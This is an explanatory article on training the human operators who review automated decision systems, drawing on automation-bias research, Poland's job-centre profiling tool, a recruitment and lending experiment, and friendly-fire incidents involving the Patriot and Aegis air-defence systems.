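# Training the human operators of automated decision systems, and the case for lifelong learning in AI

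## What operators of automated decision systems do, and why they miss errors

An automated decision-making system (ADM system) is software that makes or recommends decisions, either by following fixed rules or by machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals, employers and armed forces all use such systems. Many of these organisations also have an operator, a member of staff who reviews the system's output before it takes effect and who can, at least on paper, change or stop it. The organisation that uses the system in its own work is called the deployer, and the one that built it is called the provider.

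Human oversight protects people only if operators notice when the system is wrong, which takes knowledge. Training can supply some of that knowledge, and rules in both the European Union and Canada require it for operators. But knowledge fades, and people lose abilities they no longer practise because a machine does the work (skill loss). Airline pilots and people in some other professions have recurrent training, which repeats instruction and testing at set intervals for as long as they hold the job. Lifelong learning is the wider term for education that continues through working life, whoever provides it.

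### Systems that decide and systems that recommend

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) gives the example of a system that checks applications for a welfare benefit. The system reviews each applicant's documents, applies the eligibility criteria and returns an answer. Most applications are routine, but some do not fit the criteria, such as those where income records conflict with what the applicant declared or where hardship is undocumented.

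A welfare office can let an automated system issue decisions while an operator watches and steps in where necessary, or it can have the system recommend an outcome that a caseworker then signs. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term "decision-support system" only for the second kind. It also warns that the distinction can disappear in practice. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it has in effect let the system make the decision.

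Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were fully automated when operators rely this heavily on its recommendations.

### The task, step by step

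The caseworker first reads the output, along with any score, reason or confidence level on the screen, and then compares it with the case, including the payslips, the applicant's letter and anything the system never received. The caseworker then accepts the output, overrides it, or escalates the file to somebody with more authority or technical knowledge.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. One of its examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist spots a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. If the same mistake keeps turning up, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

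Most of the difficulty is in the comparison. Gaube and colleagues break it into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the operator must notice it, and the operator must interpret it correctly. A caseworker whose screen shows only "not eligible" lacks the information. A second could open the payslips with one click but never does. A third reads the payslips but does not know that the benefit rules treat a one-off payment differently from wages. Training could help the second and third caseworkers, but the first needs a screen that shows the relevant information.

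The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that organisations install automatic control because it does the work better than the operator, but then ask the operator to check that it is working. Most of what the operator sees is correct, which makes close attention hard to sustain.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and finds that the tendency persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnostics.

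Automation bias leads operators to make two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation. For example, the system counts an applicant's wages twice and recommends refusal, and the caseworker refuses the application even though the payslip on file shows the mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the system normally marks files with conflicting records but fails to mark one, the caseworker may miss the conflict and approve the file.

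Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both kinds of error in students doing a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, against 0.18 for those without one, although they did better over all 100 events (about 89 correct responses against 84). They also followed wrong instructions from the aid 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. This is awkward for course designers because the students already distrusted the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, and their distrust did not make them check it.

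In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish operators who never look at the contrary evidence from those who look at it and still defer to the machine. The distinction matters for training because the first group needs a habit of checking, while the second needs a better idea of when to defer. The paper also limits what counts as automation bias. Operators who had no contrary evidence within reach, or whose workload left no reasonable chance to consult it, may make the same mistake without being biased. If a caseworker has only two minutes per file, the problem is staffing, which a course on automation bias will not solve.

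Operators can also trust a system too little. Some people who have watched an algorithm fail reject its advice even when it outperforms them, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. Any course that teaches by showing trainees a machine's failures risks producing this aversion.

A more basic objection to such courses is that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects novices and experts alike. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reached this conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, after reviewing the experiments up to that time, and explained the bias mainly in terms of attention. The EDPS holds that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce the bias. The two positions are compatible, because training could reduce the bias without preventing it, but experiments would have to establish how large the reduction is and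 how long it lasts.

### Four conditions, and how far training reaches

An operator who is free of bias can still be useless, for instance if the override button does nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective if and only if the person doing it meets four conditions. In the EDPS's restatement these are:

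- **Means to intervene.** The system lets the operator step in and override its decisions.
- **Access to information.** The operator has what is necessary to understand and evaluate the decisions.
- **Agency.** The operator is able to override a decision when that is appropriate.
- **Fitting intentions.** The operator wants to do what the oversight role is for, such as keeping decisions fair.

A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person knows of both the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to.

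The restatement differs only in that the EDPS writes "agency" where Sterz and colleagues write "self-control", meaning the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Their examples of people who lack it are the exhausted, the intoxicated and those whose job is so dull that their minds wander. The EDPS says more about operators who could override the system but fear what their employer will do if they are wrong. A course might teach people to notice that their attention is slipping, but it will do little to help someone whose manager punishes overrides.

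Sterz and colleagues write that training could in principle serve all four conditions, even the means to intervene, by teaching manoeuvres that give an operator more control over the system. But training helps with some conditions more than others. It helps most with access to information, because much of what operators lack there is understanding. It can also help them stay attentive and understand what their role is for. It cannot add a missing control to the system or grant authority that the deployer withholds.

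Training can also do little to counter an employer's incentives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override them, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Better-trained staff with the same targets would probably have sent out mostly the same notices.

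Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They reason that a competent person knows what the task requires and can do it, and that the listed conditions already cover both. They add that an operator without competence is unlikely to be effective at all.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Competence here means a demonstrated ability to oversee a particular system in a particular job. It draws on three kinds of knowledge, and a deployer can easily train operators in one and assume they have learned the others.

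AI literacy, the most general kind of competence, covers the skills and knowledge anyone needs to use AI in an informed way and see its risks. A caseworker with AI literacy knows that a system can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and has heard of automation bias, but can't tell from this alone whether a particular refusal by the system is a mistake.

The caseworker needs to know the subject matter to do this, in this case benefit law and how people's incomes vary. The EDPS gives the examples of systems that look for disease in MRI scans or score mortgage applicants, which only someone with expertise in radiology or finance may be able to oversee effectively. An operator also needs a standard to judge outputs by. For instance, somebody has to decide which standard of fairness applies before an operator can look for unfair outputs.

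Operators also need to know what their particular system can and cannot do, which data it never receives, where it has failed before, and how to take control back from it. The EDPS includes most of this in its list of training content, along with a sample of the system's wrong recommendations. An experienced benefits officer may know none of this when the software arrives, and some of it will go out of date when the provider changes the software.

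*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the oversight role typically goes either to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. Each group lacks some of the other's knowledge. For example, a benefits officer may not know that the system misreads self-employed applicants, while someone trained to detect AI failures may know this but be unable to tell what such an applicant is owed.

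### Why suspicion is not enough

If operators catch more of a system's errors after a course, they may have become better at recognizing errors, or they may only be overriding more of everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes to separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for judgments from uncertain evidence. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how suspicious the operator is, or how readily they report an error on given evidence.

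The entry on the theory in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows how easily the two get mixed up. Two people take a test in which they must pick out faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first person has a higher percentage correct, 84% to 74%, but their memories are equally good. The second person scores lower only because they are more willing to say yes.

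The usual measures, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

H is the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides, and F is the share of correct outputs that the operator overrides. Z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity. A lower c means the operator demands less evidence before overriding.

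Suppose the benefits system now handles 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. An operator who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs fixes 30 decisions and spoils 28.5 on average, for a net gain of 1.5 correct decisions. The table compares this operator with three possible results of training.

| Operator | Fixed | Spoiled | Net | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
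| Before training: 60% caught, 3% wrongly overturned | 30 | 28.5 | +1.5 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| 80% caught, still 3% wrongly overturned | 40 | 28.5 | +11.5 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| 80% caught, 6% wrongly overturned | 40 | 57 | −17 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| 80% caught by suspicion alone, 9.8% wrongly overturned | 40 | 93 | −53 | 2.13 | 0.23 |

If the share of errors caught rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the net gain is 11.5. If wrongful overrides also double, there is a net loss of 17, and applicants as a group would have been better off with no checking. In the last row, training makes the operator more suspicious of the system's outputs but no better at telling which are wrong. This operator has to overturn nearly one in ten correct outputs to catch the same 80% of errors.

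This happens because errors are rare. Catching one more percentage point of the wrong outputs corrects half a case, while overriding one more percentage point of the correct outputs spoils 9.5 cases. An operator who catches 80% of the errors breaks even when wrongly overriding about 4.2% of the correct outputs. Training therefore has to raise sensitivity, because suspicion alone can do harm. The third row shows that greater suspicion can outweigh even a modest rise in sensitivity (2.13 to 2.40).

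These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad, but in real work they seldom are. Missing a breast cancer is worse than querying a legitimate bank payment. If the benefit of fixing one wrong decision outweighs the harm of spoiling 2.85 correct ones, the operator in the third row does better than the untrained one after all. A deployer has to decide how to weigh these errors before it can define good performance.

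The example also shows that an agreement rate is a poor measure of an operator's judgment. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers' judgment was really independent. That question is fair, but in the benefits example a perfect operator would also agree with the system 95% of the time, as would one who overrode 50 files at random, correcting 2.5 decisions on average and spoiling 47.5.

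Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of words contained a particular theme, most of them with AI assistance. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, meaning they told the cases apart better, but they needed the same amount of evidence as the others before answering yes. The participants were laypeople looking for themes in word puzzles, not for a machine's mistakes, so the study is only weak evidence about caseworkers. If the result does hold for them, teaching operators the subject matter will improve their judgment without changing their threshold. Deployers would have to set the threshold separately, by telling operators which of the two mistakes does more damage in their job.

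## Polish job centres, where clerks could overrule a score and rarely did

From 2014 to 2019, job centres across Poland used an automated decision-making system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the profile the software recommended, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the labour ministry's early figures.

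The ministry began work on the system in 2012, when the registered unemployment rate had reached 13.4% and more than two million people were out of work. Places on training courses, subsidised jobs and similar programmes were scarce, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, traced the system's development through internal documents and interviews. They found that the ministry wanted to restrict access to these programmes and regain some control over job centres, which local governments run.

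### From interview to profile

The software needed answers to 24 questions. It took eight from existing records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A clerk, called a client counsellor, entered the other sixteen during an interview. The questions sounded open-ended, but the counsellor had to match each reply to a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. One question, about what made it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers. The list did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although counsellors kept hearing both, according to staff accounts in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018).

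The software, which used no machine learning, gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning the person would be harder to employ. It added up the points on two scales, one for how far the person was from finding work and one for how ready they were to take a job. It then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

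The table sets out the three profiles, with the shares of unemployed people that Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives for each.

| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Share | What the person could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | Job placement and some other help, such as a subsidy for starting a business; profile II services in justified cases |
| II | Average | 65% | The widest range of services, with stricter obligations and loss of entitlements for failing to cooperate |
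| III | Lowest | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that offices hardly ever ran; no duty to look for work |

Some people in profile III saw a counsellor only twice a year. They had no procedure for appealing against the profile, and some people the researchers interviewed did not know they had been profiled. Their main protection at the job centre was therefore a counsellor's willingness to change a wrong profile.

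### Why counsellors let the score stand

Counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it, according to *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which combined interviews, documents and statistics. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article on the decision to scrap it. A later analysis, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), sorts the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

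The software made it easier for counsellors to accept a recommended profile than to change it. They could accept it without giving a reason, but had to type a justification to change it. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes. The ministry could see these changes and ask about them.

Counsellors had very little time to type a justification. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One understaffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. The national average that December was 5.2 minutes per person, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where an applicant might not want to mention an illness or a debt.

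Job centres were unusually busy in the first year because they had to profile everybody already registered as well as new arrivals. If workload had been the main obstacle, overrides should have become more common once the backlog was gone. They may have done, since Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later research, put corrections at "below 4 per cent". But interviews did not become more thorough, and in 2015, 69% lasted four minutes at most.

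Even with more time, counsellors would have needed to know what counted as a wrong profile. The statute required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not specify how much each one mattered. Counsellors had the final say, but the ministry wanted them all to decide the same way, and every override made decisions less uniform.

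Managers settled some of this uncertainty locally. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, and that practice varied with office culture. In many offices the score effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. Some counsellors adjusted the profile to suit the jobseeker.

The statistics are consistent with this local variation. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people, with a 0.58% chance of changing each profile, about three in four would have changed at least one, but only 49.3% did. Some counsellors were probably much more willing to override than others, although uneven caseloads could explain part of the gap.

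The evidence on training is less direct. Niklas includes staff competencies among the factors that shaped how job centres used the tool, but does not measure them. The ministry issued a handbook with step-by-step instructions, which allowed counsellors to change a profile when they sensed a "discrepancy" between a person's attitude and their answers, and presented unemployed people as likely to give false answers to get services. This guidance is about catching dishonest applicants, but counsellors also need to know where the questionnaire goes wrong with honest ones, for example when the true answer is missing from the list.

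Research on a single national system can show that all these pressures existed, but not how much each contributed. The ministry could have measured this by dropping the written justification in some offices, or training the staff in others, and comparing the results. The surveys make it unlikely that counsellors accepted the scores simply because they believed the computer. Many already thought it shouldn't be trusted too much, so a course warning them of this would have taught them little.

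### What a low override rate leaves open

The ministry had no way of telling how many profiles were wrong, so the 0.58% figure does not prove that counsellors approved profiles without thinking or judged badly. The ministry had set the cut-offs to produce groups of a chosen size, at first 20% of unemployed people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that nobody checked statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work.

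The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% and adjusted the formula to match. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, or "hundreds of thousands". That is at least 17 times the share of profiles that counsellors had changed in the early figures, and the adjustment had nothing to do with anyone's circumstances. If the old and new formulas gave someone different profiles, it is hard to say which one a counsellor should have treated as correct.

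Agreeing with such a tool does not show good judgment either, because a counsellor who accepts every recommendation also passes on the tool's faults. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the tool's statistical construction failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied the psychometric model (a method for measuring traits through questionnaires).

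The override rate also misses disagreements that counsellors expressed in other ways. They supplied 16 of the 24 answers themselves, so a counsellor who disliked the likely result could choose different answers and leave no override in the records. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska asked counsellors what they did when a person was homeless, which the questionnaire could not record. Some ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition". Others chose a related problem on the list, such as poor health, and still others made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The researchers describe these choices as a form of discretion that the software could not detect.

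Overriding a profile was also sometimes not worth the trouble, so a counsellor might reasonably have left a doubtful one alone. A job centre could give a person in profile I the services meant for profile II without changing the profile. Moving someone from profile III to profile II let them apply for more programmes, but it also exposed them to sanctions if they failed to cooperate, and most applicants would not have got a place.

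Self-interest could also lead clerks to leave a score unchanged. One counsellor told the researchers that not having to take care of people in profile III was "a big plus", because it left more time for those who could be helped. She may have been sincere, but this gave her little reason to look for people who had been wrongly placed in that profile.

People outside the job centres stopped the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that they were public information. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because it scored women differently from men. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had left the minister to decide which personal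 data the tool could use, instead of specifying this in the statute. This was a procedural ground and did not depend on how well counsellors had checked the scores. The government withdrew profiling the following year.

### Recruiters and lenders who often ignored the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied people who had much more freedom to disagree. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 and had them choose between applicants for a job or a loan.

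The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. To simulate doing a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received a sum of money, which was tripled, and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

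Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of the participants, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. The screen showed how each characteristic of an applicant contributed to the model's grade. The researchers also told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and no manager would question their choices.

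Participants followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but those with a model earned no more than those without.

The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals working without a model tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. With the generic model, professionals favoured men instead, and Italian applicants also lost out. Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with either model as with none.

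Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits how often they rejected the advice, but rejecting it did not protect the women whom the generic model marked down. An operator can reject nearly half of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias by accepting the rest. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of good oversight than Poland's low one.

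The experiment is a limited guide to real recruitment. Hiring experience does not help much in guessing who can add numbers quickly, so these professionals had little chance to use what they knew. The sums at stake were also small, around five euros per person, and nobody's career depended on the outcome.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. The interviewees saw their role as representing their company's point of view, and said they would put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the answers suggest that a fairness course would achieve little in a company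 whose guidelines conflict with it.

The conflict they described also appeared in the experiment. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the models' measured accuracy from about 91% or 92% to 84.5%. The researchers had no separate test data, so these figures are probably too high, but the trade-off is familiar. An employer that rewards recruiters only for the performance of the people they hire gives them a reason to prefer the discriminatory model.

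### Competence without authority, and authority without competence

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and employees' knowledge went largely to waste. Such a target discourages review, because checking a notice properly takes time and an employee who finds it wrong has one fewer to count. Polish job centres also had bonuses, but for getting people into work. These encouraged staff to spend money on the most promising applicants but didn't directly reward anyone for accepting a score.

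Cases like these suggest that competence helps only if operators also have the authority, time and motive to act on it. Polish counsellors doubted the tool but rarely changed its results. The professionals interviewed had views about fairness but would have set them aside for their employer. Someone who accepts this argument would spend the training budget on smaller caseloads and better rules.

But operators also need knowledge to use their authority. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study could choose whomever they liked and had a financial reason to choose well, yet they turned down advice that would have earned most of them more. The EDPS also notes that operators may defer to a system because they feel unqualified to challenge it, and a manager's permission to override it would not change that.

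Both sides are right that something essential can be missing, and Sterz and colleagues reflect this in their four conditions for effective oversight, all of which have to hold. But "useless" is too strong. If the software gets 100 profiles wrong, and a counsellor recognises 60 of the errors but acts on only one in ten of those, the counsellor still corrects six.

| | Acts on 1 in 10 recognised errors | Acts on half of them |
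|---|---|---|
| Recognises 60 of 100 errors | 6 corrected | 30 corrected |
| Recognises 80 of 100 errors (after training) | 8 corrected | 40 corrected |

Training adds two corrections under the old working conditions and ten under the better ones. If the counsellor started out recognising only five errors, better conditions alone could never lead to more than five corrections, and training would be the more urgent need instead.

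The calculation leaves out correct profiles that counsellors change by mistake. Because of these mistakes, giving counsellors authority without competence can be harmful rather than just wasteful. The counsellors who steered homeless people into profile III used their discretion confidently, and cut those people off from nearly all regular help. Making profiles easier to change would have helped these counsellors do this more often.

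A deployer can test whether its operators need training before it pays for a course. It could give them past cases whose correct outcome is known, let them judge these without time pressure or consequences, and compare the results with their decisions at work. Operators who miss the errors in both settings need training. Those who find them in the exercise but let similar ones through at work need more time, clearer authority or different targets. The Polish ministry could not have run this test, because it had never established what a correct profile was. Child-welfare workers elsewhere did overrule the scores they were given, so reluctance to override is not inevitable.

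## Patriot missile crews and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The US Army trained the crews of its Patriot air-defence system to trust the system's software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system had reported enemy missiles.

### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar follows each object as a "track", which the computer classifies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar). The computer bases this on the object's flight path and its response to IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An object that doesn't answer looks more hostile.

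John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crew's decision depended on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the crew is supposed to judge the classification using information from outside the system, and can still abort a missile in flight.

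The Army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army told units not to use this mode. Practice changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for an operator to control each step. By 2002, an Army manual had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

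### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no reply to an IFF query and fired in self-defence. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

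The crew had about one minute to decide and few ways to check the classification, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.

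The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were meant to cover types from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

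Hawley believes the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was the third person to die. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says instead that in the second incident Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. On that account, a crew that knew Patriot could make this mistake might have recognised the aircraft. In Hawley's account, the track did not represent an aircraft, so the director needed to know that false tracks occur and what "ready" did in automatic mode.

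An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what they were trained to do.

### What the crews had learned

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. This information never reached operator training or procedures, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

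Crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the Ministry of Defence. The training they completed covered generic threats, but not the specific weapons Iraq had or how to spot a false alarm. The Army's investigators criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills". Crews who performed the drills correctly counted as ready for combat, although the drills did not test whether they could recognise a wrong classification.

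The Defense Science Board considered it appropriate to trust the software during a heavy missile attack, when an operator who stops to question each track may respond too late. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 10,000 had set off a false missile alarm, crews would have faced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

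US Patriot units engaged 11 targets, of which two (18%) were friendly aircraft. This figure does not measure the crews' sensitivity, because it leaves out any false alarms that they recognised and let pass. It also does not account for the danger of hesitating. None of the other nine targets, all ballistic missiles, caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and a crew that waits to see whether an apparent anti-radiation missile is really an aircraft may be killed if it is a missile.

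Hawley also found that the Army tended to assign inexperienced staff to key positions in the battery control station and at battalion headquarters. After the 1991 war, it had reduced its crews' experience and training. In his account, Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds had also made the Army complacent and too trusting of the automatic mode.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had some stake in the outcome. But the RAF board, which had no such stake, also listed crew training among eight unranked contributory factors in the Tornado's loss. A working IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch however badly the Army had trained the crew.

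*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot shoot-downs as one of its cases. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon leaves most realistic testing until a system is nearly finished, when developers can no longer change much. Training then has to make up for any flaws left in the design.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 2003 incidents as examples of automation bias. The Tornado case hardly fits their definition, because the crew had little contrary evidence available and only a minute to look for it, and the IFF result matched the computer's classification. The crew did make a commission error, but a general warning about automation bias would not have told them what to look for. They would have benefited more from knowing that a descending aircraft could match the missile criteria and that IFF often failed.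 The Defense Science Board noted that many exercises had already shown how poorly IFF performed.

### The comparison with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships and, like Patriot, can identify tracks and fire without a human command. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to argue that an organisation's training and doctrine can create automation bias or restrain it. In their account, the Army's default mode and drills favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured human ones. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

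That manual is weaker evidence than it appears. It also tells officers that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way. The manual appeared three years after the worst Aegis accident, so it cannot show what the sailors involved had learned beforehand.

In that accident, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but that the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They treat this as a bias against automation. But their notes mention Navy research that pointed to the design of the Aegis displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency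 to notice what fits an existing belief. Either could lead sailors to misread a screen they trusted.

In December 2024, a month after their study, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet just after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. IFF had been failing for weeks, and Link 16, the network that shares data between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators nevertheless found an "expectation and false belief" that both were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

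The U.S. Navy said the causes included a lack of joint training between the cruiser Gettysburg and the rest of the carrier group, and a failure by people on board to challenge the mistake forcefully. The Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. An official in the group complained that their joint exercise lasted only two days, leaving no time to try something else when a procedure did not work.

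| Incident | System | What the crew believed | What was wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | A military aircraft was descending | Aegis showed a civilian aircraft climbing | Nearly 300 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | An anti-radiation missile was approaching | The computer had misclassified an aircraft with faulty IFF | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | A ballistic missile was approaching | The system had reported a false missile | 1 |
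| F/A-18s, 2024 | Aegis | All friendly aircraft had landed | IFF and the data link had been failing | 0 |

Training and doctrine may help explain why the failures took different forms. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong report from the computer, whereas the Vincennes crew got the facts wrong even though the computer's report was correct. This explanation fits the Gettysburg case less well, because its crew relied on equipment that they had reason to doubt. A crew may not remember a manual's warning about faulty IFF during an attack at night.

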